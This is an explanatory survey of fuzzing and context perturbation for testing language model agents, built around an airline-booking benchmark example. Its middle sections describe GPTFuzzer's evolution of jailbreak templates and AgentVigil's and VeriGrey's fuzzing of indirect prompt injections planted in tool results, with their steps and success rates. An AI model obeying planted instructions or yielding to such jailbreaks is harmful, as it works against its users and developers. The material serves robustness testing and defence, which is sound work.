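# Prompt fuzzing and systematic context perturbation in testing language model agents

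## What an agent reads and what a test can change

A language model agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools and reading their results. A tool is ordinary software, such as a database query or a booking function. Companies use agents to answer customers and write code, where a mistake can alter real records. Developers therefore run an agent on tasks whose right outcome they know, then change something and run it again. Prompt fuzzing changes the spelling, format or phrasing of the request. In systematic context perturbation, the tester follows a written plan to change other things that can affect the agent's choices, such as what a tool returns or what a database holds.

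### One customer, one flight

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), from the company Sierra, tests agents in a small simulated airline. The airline's database holds 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent has thirteen tools, most of them for reading or changing that database, and a second language model plays the customer. For example, a customer who has fallen ill might ask the agent to move a flight from 20 May to 21 May.

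An agent's context is everything the model reads when it chooses its next step. Before the customer types anything, the context already contains two long texts. The first is the system instructions, which here consist of the airline's policy with the current date and time at the top. Under the policy, the agent may not change the flights on a basic economy ticket. It may change them on any other ticket if the origin, destination and trip type stay the same, and it must get an explicit "yes" before it alters a booking. The second text is the set of tool descriptions, which give each tool's name, a short account of what it does, and the arguments it takes. These two texts are most of what the agent reads. When Yao and colleagues ran GPT-4o on a related set of retail tasks, input accounted for 95.9% of the agent's cost, mainly because of the policy and the tool descriptions.

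The request then arrives, in τ-bench's case in pieces, because the simulated customer answers the agent's questions one at a time. A model plays the customer and generates new wording for its replies in every run. The agent asks for a user ID and a reservation number, then calls `get_reservation_details`, which returns the flights, the passengers, the cabin, the time of booking and whether the customer bought insurance. A second call, to search for flights on 21 May, returns seats and prices.

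Every message, tool call and result goes into the history, which the model reads at each later step. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) calls the full record of a run, including the agent's reasoning, a trajectory, and notes that trajectories in software repair often exceed 40 steps. After that many steps, the original request is a small fraction of the text.

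Many agents in use also have memory that lasts from one conversation to the next, which the simulated airline lacks. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) describes a coding agent, Claude Code, that saves notes automatically and loads some tool descriptions only after searching for them. Anthropic writes that the user's prompt is "only a small part of the context it gets". An airline assistant with such a memory might retrieve a note that this customer prefers mornings, or an outdated note that wrongly describes the ticket as economy.

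The database is outside the context. It is part of the environment state, the facts held outside the model, which reach the model only when a tool reads them. If the assistant never looks up the reservation, it will behave the same way whatever the cabin field contains, so a tester who runs the task once with a basic economy ticket and once with an economy ticket will see it fail one of the two runs. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) therefore counts the initial database state as part of each test case, along with the customer's scenario and the behaviour expected of the agent.

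For the customer who is ill, three fields in the record settle what the assistant ought to do:

- With an economy or business ticket, the change goes through.
- With a basic economy ticket, the assistant must refuse the change. It may cancel the trip, leaving the customer free to book again, if the booking is less than 24 hours old or the customer has insurance, which covers illness.
- With a basic economy ticket that is older than 24 hours and uninsured, it may neither change nor cancel.

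So the same request, word for word, has three different correct outcomes. The agent can find the right one only by combining the reason given in the request, the rule and the current time in the system instructions, and the fields in a tool result. The tool that changes flights does not check the basic economy rule, so it will not block a change that breaks the rule.

The importance of the parts other than the request depends on their content. When Yao and colleagues deleted the policy from the system instructions, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks, but only from 61.2% to 56.8% on the retail tasks, where the rules are closer to common sense. Two years later, Anthropic cut more than 80% of Claude Code's system instructions for its newest models and saw no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. The results may differ because a model cannot guess an airline's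 baggage allowance but can infer a project's commenting style from the surrounding code. That explanation is plausible, but the models and tasks differ too much to confirm it.

### Fuzzing, from line noise to guided search

Fuzzing began with an accident that Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) describe in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*. One of them was working from home over a telephone line during a thunderstorm when the rain put stray characters on the line, which made programs crash. Miller turned the idea into a project for a graduate class at the University of Wisconsin in autumn 1988, and the study appeared in a journal in December 1990.

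A program named `fuzz` printed up to 100,000 random characters, and a script fed them to one Unix utility after another and looked for the file that Unix leaves behind after a crash. The team tested 88 utilities, including editors, compilers and mail programs, on seven versions of Unix. On each version they tested at length, between a quarter and a third of the utilities crashed or hung. The team acknowledged that this was a coarse measure of correctness, because a utility that printed nonsense and then stopped normally counted as a success. It still found many bugs, and *Fuzz Revisited* (1995) reports that a "distressingly large number" of utilities crashed when the experiment was repeated five years later.

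Purely random input rarely gets far into a program that checks its input first. Modern fuzzers deal with this by learning from each run. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriGrey*, describe the standard loop, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Choose an input from a stored collection.
2. Mutate it, for instance by changing or deleting a few bytes.
3. Run the program on the result, while recording which branches of the code execute.
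4. If the run reached a branch that no earlier input had reached, add the new input to the collection.
5. If the program crashed, save the input as a failure. Return to step 1.

Step 4 matters most because a variant that gets past the first check in a file reader becomes the starting point for variants that may get past the second. The loop also needs very little human attention and can run at large scale. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) puts the output of Google's OSS-Fuzz service at about ten trillion test inputs a day.

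Fuzzing terms apply to agents with small adjustments. A seed is a starting test case from which a tester makes variants, here the sick customer's request together with the reservation behind it. (Miller and colleagues used the word for the number that starts a random number generator, a sense still in use.) A perturbation operator is a rule that turns one test case into another, such as paraphrasing the request or cutting a tool result short, and the perturbation space is the set of all test cases that a given set of operators can produce. The budget is the limit on a campaign, counted in runs, tokens or money. Testers reach it much sooner than in ordinary fuzzing. One retail task cost Yao and colleagues about 61 cents in 2024, including the customer's side of the conversation. As Böhme stresses, a campaign that ends without a failure does not show that no fault exists.

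An oracle is the procedure that decides whether a run was a failure. The oracle used by Miller and colleagues checked for a crash or a hang. An agent that rebooks the wrong passenger does not crash, so τ-bench compares the database at the end of the conversation with the single correct final state, and checks that the agent's replies contain any facts the customer needed.

This oracle is fast and objective, but it can wrongly pass or fail an agent. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent could pass after changing a record without the customer's "yes". An agent can also fail because the task itself is faulty. Princeton's HAL keeps only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks in the curated version described on its page *Benchmark*. The rest had problems such as answer keys that contradict the policy or descriptions too vague to have one answer. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, released in March 2026, includes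 corrections for wrong expected actions and ambiguities in the same domain. The sick customer's case is also ambiguous. The policy lets any customer pay to change cabin, and it does not forbid an assistant from upgrading a basic economy ticket to economy and then moving the flight. The tester has to decide before the run whether that is good service or evasion of a rule.

The fuzzing loop is harder to apply to agents, because an agent can do quite different things while executing the same code. Coverage is the share of a defined set of items that the tests have exercised, and researchers have not agreed on which items should replace code branches when the tests target an agent.

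### What to change, and how to choose the changes

Prompt-level fuzzing generates many variants of the request text given to the agent, while the rest of the context and the environment stay fixed. Systematic context perturbation changes named parts of the context or environment state according to a stated design of factors and values. A factor is something the tester varies, such as the cabin, and its values are the possible settings, such as basic economy, economy and business.

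These definitions differ both in what the tester changes and in how the tester picks the changes. The tester can change the request or the rest of what the agent reads and acts on, and can pick the changes by random search or from a design. Either method can be used with either target, as the airline task shows.

| | Random choice | Stated design |
|---|---|---|
| **The request** | A language model writes five casual rewordings of the request, with typos and abbreviations | The tester prepares the request at four named levels of rewording and runs every level |
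| **The rest of the context, or the environment state** | Each tool call has a 20% chance of drawing a fault, such as a timeout or a server error | The tester leaves the request alone and runs all twelve combinations of cabin (three values), age of booking (two) and insurance (two) |

Prompt-level fuzzing covers the whole top row of the table, though in practice most of it falls on the left. Systematic context perturbation belongs at the bottom right, although a design may also vary the wording of the request as one factor among others. Neither term covers random faults in tool results, which are fuzzing applied to the context.

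If a designed set of database changes finds more failures than random rewordings, the gain might come from reaching parts of the agent's situation that rewording leaves alone, or from choosing cases systematically and without repeats. A tester can separate these explanations only by comparing more combinations of what is changed and how cases are chosen. Designs can also grow large quickly. *τ²-Bench* (2025), a successor to τ-bench, uses functions to set up starting conditions and a program to combine small subtasks, which yields 2,285 tasks.

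Three of the four cells in the table draw on *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, in which Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on the 26 sound airline tasks and on a second benchmark of general assistant work. To vary the request, they had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task. They defined four levels of paraphrasing, from synonym swaps to the fragments and typos of real users, and used the last level for their main results. They also instructed the simulated customer to keep the same style in later messages, since otherwise only the opening message would have changed.

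For the rest of the context, they injected random faults into tool calls and changed the format of tool results and tool descriptions using the middle of three presets. Under that preset, `flight_number` becomes `flightNumber` and a departure at 14:00:00 becomes 2:00 PM, but the underlying database stays the same. For each kind of change, they divided the accuracy with the change by the accuracy without it and capped the ratio at 1.

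Most models scored close to the cap under both the faults and the format changes, but rewording still separated them, which Rabanser and colleagues call counterintuitive. This supports varying the prompt, but the agents met fewer faults than it seems. In the published procedure, the software that injects a fault first retries the call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. A fault therefore reaches the agent in 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 10.5%, of the cases in which one is drawn. With a 20% chance of drawing one, that is about 2% of calls, so an agent that makes ten calls would meet a fault in roughly one task out of five. The format changes were also mild, because they were designed to preserve meaning. None of them turned an economy ticket into a basic economy one or made a booking a day older, which are the changes that would alter what the sick customer's assistant ought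 to do.

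## How fuzzing an agent differs from fuzzing a program

Fuzzing suits ordinary software because a program can at least try to read a randomly edited file. Crashes are easy to detect, and newly executed code is a good sign of new behaviour. The program also nearly always does the same thing with the same input, and each run takes milliseconds. With agents, each of these advantages shrinks or disappears, so researchers have had to redesign each part of the fuzzing loop.

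### Inputs have to stay readable

A conventional fuzzer flips bits and shuffles bytes. In the sick customer's request, most such edits would leave typos that the model can easily read. A few would turn 21 May into 24 May, making it a sensible request for a different flight, so the tester's expected answer would be wrong. Others would break the message format used by the surrounding software and end the run before the model did anything of interest.

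In *FLARE*, Hui, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 16 small open-source multi-agent applications. They compared their tool, FLARE, with two byte-level fuzzers for Python programs and a fuzzer that generates varied natural-language requests. The byte-level edits caused formatting errors that cut off the exchange between agents. The natural-language fuzzer executed more of the code.

Fuzzers for agents therefore usually have a language model edit the text, with operators such as "rephrase" and "shorten" instead of "flip a bit". The text stays readable, but every edit requires a model call, and the model may change the meaning without anyone noticing. FLARE leaves the request alone once the loop is running, because a changed request may have a different right answer. Instead, it varies which model the agents use, the order in which they speak, and the temperature, which controls how random a model's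 word choices are.

### Failures that do not crash

FLARE reported 61 failures, only five of which were crashes. In one of the others, an agent told to analyse property listings in Rome processed data for Milan. FLARE has two language models compare each run with a specification, while the three rival fuzzers could detect only crashes and found between two and six each. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that FLARE searches better. But if the language models judged the runs correctly, which is a separate question, a crash detector would have missed 56 of the 61 failures in FLARE's runs.

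A fuzzer can produce thousands of variants, too many for anyone to write out the correct final database for each one. Metamorphic testing, which T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed in 1998, works without these answers. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) explains that the tester specifies how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. This rule is called a metamorphic relation. For example, a number and its negative must have the same square, which a tester can check without knowing the square. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) writes such a relation as R_i ⇒ R_o, where R_i links the inputs and R_o links their outputs. A test reports a fault when R_i holds and R_o does not.

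For agents, such a rule cannot use the text of the reply as the output. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026), agents given the same task repeatedly produced final replies that matched word for word less than 5% of the time. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) compares final states instead. Each of its relations pairs a change in the task description with an expected relation between the final states, usually equivalence. In a travel task, it compares the reservation's status and the passenger's name, but not the steps the agent took.

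The airline assistant can serve for two relations:

- **No change expected.** The customer holds an economy ticket, and the tester rewords the request. Both runs must end with the customer on the 21 May flight and the rest of the database as it was.
- **A specific change expected.** The request stays the same word for word. The booking is more than 24 hours old and uninsured, and the tester changes the cabin field from economy to basic economy. With the economy ticket the reservation must move to 21 May. With the basic economy ticket it must stay exactly as it was (assuming the tester has ruled out upgrading the ticket first).

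An assistant that refuses every request would always satisfy the no-change relation, because it never alters the database, but it would fail the other relation. Gupta's formula in its usual form has the same gap, because it requires only that both runs get the same verdict, so two failures satisfy it. Gupta's tasks also check whether the final state is correct, which catches such cases, but a tester who relies on relations alone needs some that require a change.

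### The same input can pass and then fail

AFL++, a widely used software fuzzer, displays a figure called stability, which is the percentage of edges (steps from one block of code to the next) that behave identically when the fuzzer sends the same input repeatedly. It should be 100%. The more edges are unstable, the harder it is for the fuzzer to recognise a path that is really new.

Agents are much less stable than programs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) had agents built on three open-weight models attempt 500 programming tasks ten times in each configuration, for 60,000 runs in all. One agent solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% in all five, so its result varied between attempts on 37.4% of the tasks. Setting the temperature to 0, which should make a model always pick the most likely next word, did not remove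 the variation. Rounding errors and the way servers batch requests still cause small differences, and runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text and went on to different solutions.

Random variation between runs complicates metamorphic testing. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 80% of the time, whether or not the task is reworded. If the tester runs each version once, the results will disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. A single disagreement is therefore poor evidence that the rewording caused the failure, and both versions need repeated runs. Huo and colleagues compare this to flaky tests in ordinary software, which pass and fail with no change to the code, and point out that developers may be unable to tell a real defect from random variation in sampling.

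### Billions of runs against thousands

Repeating agent runs is expensive. When the security company Appknox fuzzed an archive-reading library with AFL++, each copy of the fuzzer made about 394 executions per second. Appknox counted about 3.3 billion executions in one phase of the campaign, and the campaign's crashes came from two distinct bugs. These are one vendor's figures, and speeds vary widely between targets, but no agent test runs nearly as fast or as many times.

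In the main experiment on VeriGrey, a fuzzer for agents, Zhang and colleagues ran 97 campaigns for each combination of method and model, with at most 100 runs of the agent per campaign. At Appknox's speed, one copy of AFL++ would finish the maximum total of 9,700 runs in about 25 seconds. For Gemini CLI, a Google coding agent that takes more steps per task, they halved the limit to 50 runs because of the cost.

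The number of runs is also a poor measure of how much computation testing takes, since one run may be many times longer than another. The programming runs in the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues averaged about 426,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). *ChainFuzzer* (2026), a study of security holes that arise when one tool's output flows into another, instead reports 3.02 vulnerabilities per million tokens, or about one per 330,000.

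When a fuzzer is limited to few runs, its results depend more on the quality of its starting texts, its operators and its rule for choosing seeds. An inefficient operator does little harm in a loop that runs billions of times, but VeriGrey's 100 runs had to cover 8.7 separate goals on average, which left between 11 and 12 attempts per goal.

### GPTFuzzer and success as the only signal

In *GPTFUZZER*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to apply the whole fuzzing loop to prompts. They tested chat models that take one message and give one reply, without tools. They looked for jailbreaks, texts that get a model to answer questions its developers trained it to refuse.

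The seed pool began with 77 templates that people had written and shared, each with a blank for the question. In every round, the fuzzer picked a template, and ChatGPT applied one of five operators to it: writing a new template in the same style, merging it with another template, lengthening it, shortening it, or rephrasing it. The fuzzer then tried the new template on the target, and a small classifier judged the reply. The fuzzer added the new template to the pool if it worked and discarded it otherwise.

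Yu and colleagues used a tree search to pick the template. Each new template is a child of the one it came from. The search starts at the root and, at each fork, takes the branch with the highest score, based on its past success plus a bonus if it has seldom been tried. To keep one lucky early template from dominating, the search sometimes stops partway down and gives less credit to successes deeper in the tree.

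The tree search and the variety of operators both mattered. Against Llama-2-7B-Chat, which resisted most of the original templates, the full system's best template worked on 60% of 100 test questions. Choosing seeds at random instead of by tree search lowered this to 37%, and using only one operator lowered it to between 23% and 47%, depending on the operator. The limit of 50,000 queries allowed only about 500 new templates, because each was tried on all 100 questions. Trying each template on many questions also gave it a graded score instead of a yes-or-no result.

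Wang, Siu and colleagues (2025) adapted this approach to agents in *AGENTFUZZER*, later renamed AgentVigil. They tested for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. They warn that success or failure alone is such a sparse signal that the fuzzing may become a random search. They therefore tried each variant on many tasks and gave it a bonus when it succeeded on a task where every earlier variant had failed.

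Wang and colleagues tested their fuzzing loop on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, messaging, travel and banking tools, with an agent built on OpenAI's o3-mini. The benchmark's hand-written attack succeeded on 38% of the tasks. Their larger collection of starting texts reached 63% before any fuzzing, and ten rounds of fuzzing raised this to 71%. The starting texts therefore accounted for 25 of the 33 percentage points of improvement, and fuzzing added the other eight.

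### VeriGrey and the sequence of tool calls

A failed attempt can still be informative if the fuzzer can observe what the agent did. Software fuzzers get this information from branch coverage, but Zhang and colleagues argue that branch coverage reveals little about an agent's behavior. The agent's own code runs identically whether the agent reads a file or overwrites it, because the choice happens inside the model. Tests of multi-agent applications support this argument. In one application, a workflow designer, all four fuzzers executed every branch, after which branch coverage could no longer guide them, and FLARE reported five failures there that were not crashes.

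VeriGrey uses the sequence of tool calls instead. Like AgentVigil, it looks for indirect prompt injections, so the user's request stays fixed while the planted text in a tool result varies. By the definitions used so far, it is a fuzzer of the context and not a case of prompt-level fuzzing. It works as follows:

1. Add a logging layer to every tool, which records the tool's name and arguments at each call.
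2. Run the agent on the starting texts and store the sequences of calls that result.
3. Choose a text from the pool and decide how many variants to make from it. The text earns one variant for leading to a new tool, one for a new transition between two tools, and one for a new sequence as a whole.
4. Have a language model write a variant, and run the agent on it. If the agent carries out the planted task, save the variant as a vulnerability. If it does not, but the sequence of calls is new, add the variant to the pool.
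5. Stop when every planted task has succeeded once, or after 100 runs.

In step 4, a text that failed can stay in the pool if the agent did something it had not done before, whereas GPTFuzzer would have discarded it. VeriGrey also has its own operator, which relates the planted text to whatever the user asked the agent to do. Earlier fuzzers rewrite a text without regard to the situation.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, VeriGrey got 70.7% of the planted tasks to succeed at least once, compared with 37.7% for a black-box baseline that ignores tool calls. That is a gain of 33 percentage points, which Zhang and colleagues report as 33% in their summary. The gain was smaller with Gemini 2.5 Flash (10.6 points) and Qwen-3 235B (14.1 points). On Gemini CLI, VeriGrey succeeded on nine of ten planted tasks and the baseline on six.

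The baseline was fairly weak. AgentVigil's code was not public at the time, so Zhang and colleagues wrote a black-box fuzzer inspired by it. Their fuzzer kept every variant and mutated each one once, without the scoring and tree search that Wang and colleagues had found useful. A better black-box fuzzer might have closed some of the gap.

### Feedback or operators

The baseline lacks both VeriGrey's feedback and its operator, so the 33 points cannot say which of them helped. Zhang and colleagues also ran VeriGrey with each part switched off in turn. If the baseline stands in for a version with neither part, their results with GPT-4.1 fill all four combinations:

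| Planted tasks that succeeded | All tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part (black-box baseline) | 37.7% | 11.3% |
| Feedback from tool calls only | 44.0% | 13.4% |
| Context-linked operator only | 59.6% | 21.6% |
| Both (full VeriGrey) | 70.7% | 43.3% |

Across all tasks, the operator accounts for most of the gain. It adds 21.9 points without feedback and 26.7 with feedback, about two-thirds to four-fifths of the total gain. Feedback adds 6.3 points without the operator and 11.1 with it.

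The results differ on the hard tasks, which take more steps or involve more sensitive actions. There the operator alone adds about 10 points and feedback alone about 2, but together they add 32. One plausible reason is that a long task offers many ways to succeed partially. Feedback keeps the partly successful attempts for further work, which helps only if the operator can produce them.

These figures include no measure of spread across repeated campaigns, so the smallest differences could be due to chance. The two parts also overlap, because the full system shows the variant-writing model which tools the agent called after the last attempt. Some of the feedback may therefore help by improving the rewriting rather than the choice of seeds.

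*Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) tests the same question on skills, packages of instructions and code that an agent loads when it needs them, and has a stronger result for feedback inside the loop. The full fuzzer found 104 vulnerabilities, 75 with its starting texts and 29 by mutation. Without feedback, mutation found only 11. When a generic template replaced starting texts written for the particular path through each skill's code, the total fell from 104 to 46. The study's percentages refer to different stages, and it cautions against using them to rank the parts. In plain counts, though, the fuzzer found 58 fewer vulnerabilities with the generic starting texts and 18 fewer without feedback. Operators matter in tests of agent memory too, where *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (2026) reports fewer failures after any one of six kinds of mutation is removed.

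One problem with using tool sequences as feedback is that they can vary between runs of the same input. Yagubyan ran 19 office tasks ten times each on six models, with simulated tools that always gave the same answer to the same call. Ten runs of a task produced an average of 1.6 to 3.3 different sequences of tool names, depending on the model. The arguments varied more than the order of tools, scoring 0.69 compared with 0.87 on a scale where 1 means identical. VeriGrey records names and arguments together, so a second run of an unchanged text could easily count as new behaviour, and the pool may fill up with texts whose behaviour seemed new only by chance.

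Comparing only tool names, without their arguments, would reduce the noise, and Yagubyan's results give some support for this. Agents got 90.2% of runs right when the order of tools was steady and 61.2% when it was not. Variation in the arguments had no clear link to success. In a security test, however, the address on an email may be the only difference between the user's task and the attacker's, so a tester would have to decide for each tool which arguments to compare.

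A correct run and a policy violation can also produce the same tool sequence. Suppose the airline assistant looks up the reservation, searches for flights on 21 May and moves the customer without considering the cabin. It makes the same calls with the same arguments whether the ticket is economy, where the change is correct, or basic economy, where it breaks the policy. The runs differ in what the first call returns, but VeriGrey does not use call results to measure novelty. An oracle would catch the violation if the fuzzer happened to run that case, but the feedback would not guide the fuzzer towards it.

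## Changing the format and encoding of the input

A format change alters the layout of a text but keeps its words. A tester might swap a colon for a dash, put the labels in capitals, reorder the fields, or move the same facts into JSON or XML, two standard layouts for data that software reads. An encoding change alters the characters or tokens beneath a text that a person reads as the same. Here is the sick customer's request in five versions, with an invented reservation number:

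| Change | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| None | Reservation: AB4KO7, new date: 21 May |
| Separators and casing | RESERVATION - AB4KO7; NEW DATE - 21 May |
| Order of fields | New date: 21 May, reservation: AB4KO7 |
| JSON layout | {"reservation": "AB4KO7", "new_date": "21 May"} |
| Encoding | Reservation: АB4KO7, new date: 21 May (the first letter of the number is a Cyrillic А) |

A short script can produce thousands of such variants without calling a model. The meaning rarely changes, so the tester can nearly always require the same final database state. A date rewritten as 05/06 is an exception, because it could fall in May or June. The Cyrillic letter causes a different problem. The airline's database compares characters, so a search for the number as typed finds no reservation, even if the agent understood the request. The tester has to decide beforehand whether the agent should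 correct the letter or ask the customer to type the number again.

### How text becomes tokens

A language model does not receive letters. A separate program, the tokeniser, cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and gives each one a number, which the model uses to look up a list of values. Most current tokenisers rely on byte-pair encoding, which Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Broken Tokens?*:

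1. Split a large body of text into bytes, the units in which computers store characters.
2. Find the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often, merge it into a new token, and add that token to the vocabulary.
3. Repeat step 2 until the vocabulary is large enough.
4. To encode a new text, split it into bytes and apply the same merges in the same order.

A tokeniser encodes common words as single tokens and rare words as several. The same text always produces the same token sequence, but text that only looks the same may produce a different one. For example, replacing the Latin "a" in a familiar word with a Cyrillic "а" changes one byte to two in UTF-8, so the merges that built the word no longer apply and the tokeniser splits it into smaller pieces.

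Ordinary formatting has similar effects. Many tokenisers have one token for "hello" and another for "hello" with a space in front. GPT-4's tokeniser cuts long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 1337 becomes "133" and "7", while 1,337 becomes "1", a comma and "337". A model has to learn from its training data that these sequences mean the same thing, and testers have to measure how well it has learned this.

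### Typos and unusual characters

Typos are a borderline case because a reader notices them but can usually still understand the text. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, built a generator that imitates human typing errors. It replaces a letter with one from a neighbouring key, adds or drops a letter, or swaps two letters typed by different hands. It leaves numbers intact, whether written as digits or words, so that a typo cannot change the right answer.

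They tested 18 open models in up to 12 languages, on tasks such as reading comprehension, translation and mathematics. With one typo per ten words, the average score fell by 9.9% for the smallest Gemma model and 3.7% for the largest. Size did not help as clearly in the Qwen family, where the small and large models both lost 5.7% and the middle one lost 8.2%. The Gemma models did slightly better in English with typos than without, but lost 10.6% in Bengali and 11.9% in Russian.

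How a tester makes typos can matter more than any of this. On school mathematics with seven typos per ten words, one Gemma model scored 38.8% when the typos followed the keyboard layout and 12.0% when they used arbitrary letters. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model had already seen realistic errors in its training data. A fuzzer that inserts random letters would therefore overstate how much real customers' typos lower performance. It would also miss errors from typing methods other than direct keypresses. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) notes that most studies focus on English and pay little attention to input errors specific to Japanese.

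In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) made the best-controlled measurements of how lookalike and invisible characters affect accuracy. They trained 14 models of about a billion parameters each, identical except for the tokeniser, and asked them simple questions in five languages. They measured the relative drop in accuracy, (clean − changed) / clean, so a fall from 80% to 60% counts as 0.25.

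| Change | Average relative drop |
|---|---|
| Look-alike letters, English | 0.11 |
| Invisible zero-width characters, Farsi | 0.24 |
| Invisible zero-width characters, Chinese | −0.01 |
| Styled text such as circled or upside-down letters, English | 0.53 |

Farsi writers use some invisible characters to control how letters join, which probably explains why misplaced ones do more harm in Farsi than in Chinese.

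One defence is to normalise the text before the model reads it, using a standard procedure called NFKC that replaces many styled characters with plain ones. Thanks to NFKC, one tokeniser in the set had a drop of only 0.11 on styled text, while all the others lost more than half their accuracy. However, NFKC is irreversible and can destroy information, for example by turning 10² into 102. It also doesn't correct upside-down letters or convert Cyrillic letters to Latin ones, so it would not repair the customer's reservation number.

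These were small models. When Altıntaş and colleagues gave the same questions to 20 existing models, most of them larger or trained for much longer, the average drop from English noise (typos, look-alikes, bad spacing) was 0.06 instead of 0.15. For styled text it was still 0.46. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that widely used assistants recognise and silently correct many look-alikes, but not all. Gemini could not recognise one variant of the digit 7 that people read easily. In an airline test, such a character could appear in a flight number.

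### The same characters, cut differently

A tester who controls the tokeniser can split the same text into different tokens without changing any characters. The word "cat" can be one token, or "c" and "at", or three single letters, and the number of possible splits grows exponentially with the length of the text. Splits other than the tokeniser's usual one almost never appear in the model's training data.

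Language models cope fairly well when English text is split into tokens in unusual ways. Zheng and colleagues split the text into tokens at random on 20 benchmarks and found that Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance, Llama-3.1-8B 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B 73.1%. With every letter as its own token, the figures were 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%. Unusual splits sometimes improved performance. Grouping the digits of ten-digit numbers in threes from the right, as people write them, raised Llama's accuracy at adding and subtracting them from 36.5% to 70.2%.

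The result does not hold in other languages. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) repeated the test in 27 languages. Llama-3.1-8B lost 23.8% of its performance on average, about twice its loss in the English study, while Qwen3-8B lost 11.4% and Gemma-3-12B lost 9.9%. The two studies used different benchmarks, so the comparison with the English study is only rough.

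Most people who test agents cannot use this operator, because commercial models take in text and tokenise it themselves. But it helps explain what invisible characters do. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) inserted them after every character of school mathematics problems, as a way to stop exam candidates from pasting questions into a chatbot. The word "the" then becomes six tokens, one for each letter and each invisible character.

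| Invisible characters after each visible one | Qwen3-30B | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 94.4% |
| One | 57.5% | 88.5% |
| Three | 2.2% | 70.6% |

Inserting invisible characters both breaks up words and adds clutter. Zhuo and colleagues also measured the effect of breaking up words alone. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-30B scored 94.1% on normal text, 91.4% when every character was a separate token, and 43.4% when an invisible character followed each one, so the clutter caused nearly all of the loss. Telling the model to remove the invisible characters raised its score to 66.0%. Text that a customer copies from a web page would contain a few stray characters at most, so this stress test does not predict how much performance would drop with such text. Unusual encodings can also weaken a model's safety training, but this section is about whether an agent still does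 its ordinary job.

### Format grammars and FormatSpread

Systematic work on format began with simple question answering. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) introduced FormatSpread, a tool that generates many layouts of a prompt and looks for the ones on which a model does best and worst.

The layouts come from a grammar, a small set of rules for building valid formats. Its basic unit is a field:

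`field = f(d) s <text>`

Here d is a label such as "Passage", f sets its casing, s is a separator such as a colon, and `<text>` marks where the content goes. Another rule joins fields with a chosen spacing c:

`format = field₁ c field₂ c … c fieldₙ`

Another rule covers lists of options. For a label such as "Option (A)", the published settings allow four casings, four gap widths, six bracket styles and six numbering systems, or up to 576 combinations, not counting the choice of separator. Two formats are equivalent if the same rules build them from the same labels. For example, "PASSAGE - " may replace "Passage: ", but "Text: " may not, because that would change a word.

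Testing every format on every question would require too many evaluations, so Sclar and colleagues treated the search as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which each format is an option with an unknown accuracy. The tool keeps a count of right and wrong answers for each format. In each round it draws a plausible accuracy for every format from those counts, then tests the format with the highest draw on a few more questions. It uses half of its evaluations to look for the best format and half to look for the worst. With 320 formats and 2,500 questions, the tool needed only 5% of the full set of evaluations to estimate the gap between the best and worst formats to within two accuracy points.

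Keeping a promising variant and mutating it again, as a fuzzer does, would have been little use here, because a format's accuracy did not predict the accuracy of similar formats. When Sclar and colleagues made two small format changes in a row, accuracy rose both times or fell both times in about a third of cases, which is the rate expected if the three accuracies were in random order. The results also transferred poorly between models. A format that beat another on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 also beat it on the 13-billion version only 57% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

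The study measures sensitivity as the spread, which is the highest accuracy across the formats minus the lowest. Over 53 tasks with ten formats each, the median spread was 7.5 points. The study's summary highlights a much larger gap of 76 points on LLaMA-2-13B. In a wider search over 320 formats, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56, while LLaMA-2-70B had a median of 17.1 and a maximum of 87.6. All these models are now several generations old.

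### Spread grows with the number of formats

Suppose three formats score 78%, 83% and 80%. The spread is 83 − 78, or 5 points. Adding another format can't reduce the spread. A fourth format at 81% would leave it at 5 points, and one at 75% would raise it to 8.

The spread therefore grows even when format has no effect. Imagine an agent that has an 80% chance of success on each of 100 tasks, whatever the layout. Its score on one pass through the tasks has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points. The expected gap between the highest and lowest of several such scores is a known multiple of that figure:

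| Formats tried | Multiple of the standard deviation | Expected spread from chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 4.5 points |
| 5 | 2.33 | 9.3 points |
| 10 | 3.08 | 12.3 points |
| 20 | 3.73 | 14.9 points |
| 100 | 5.02 | 20.1 points |

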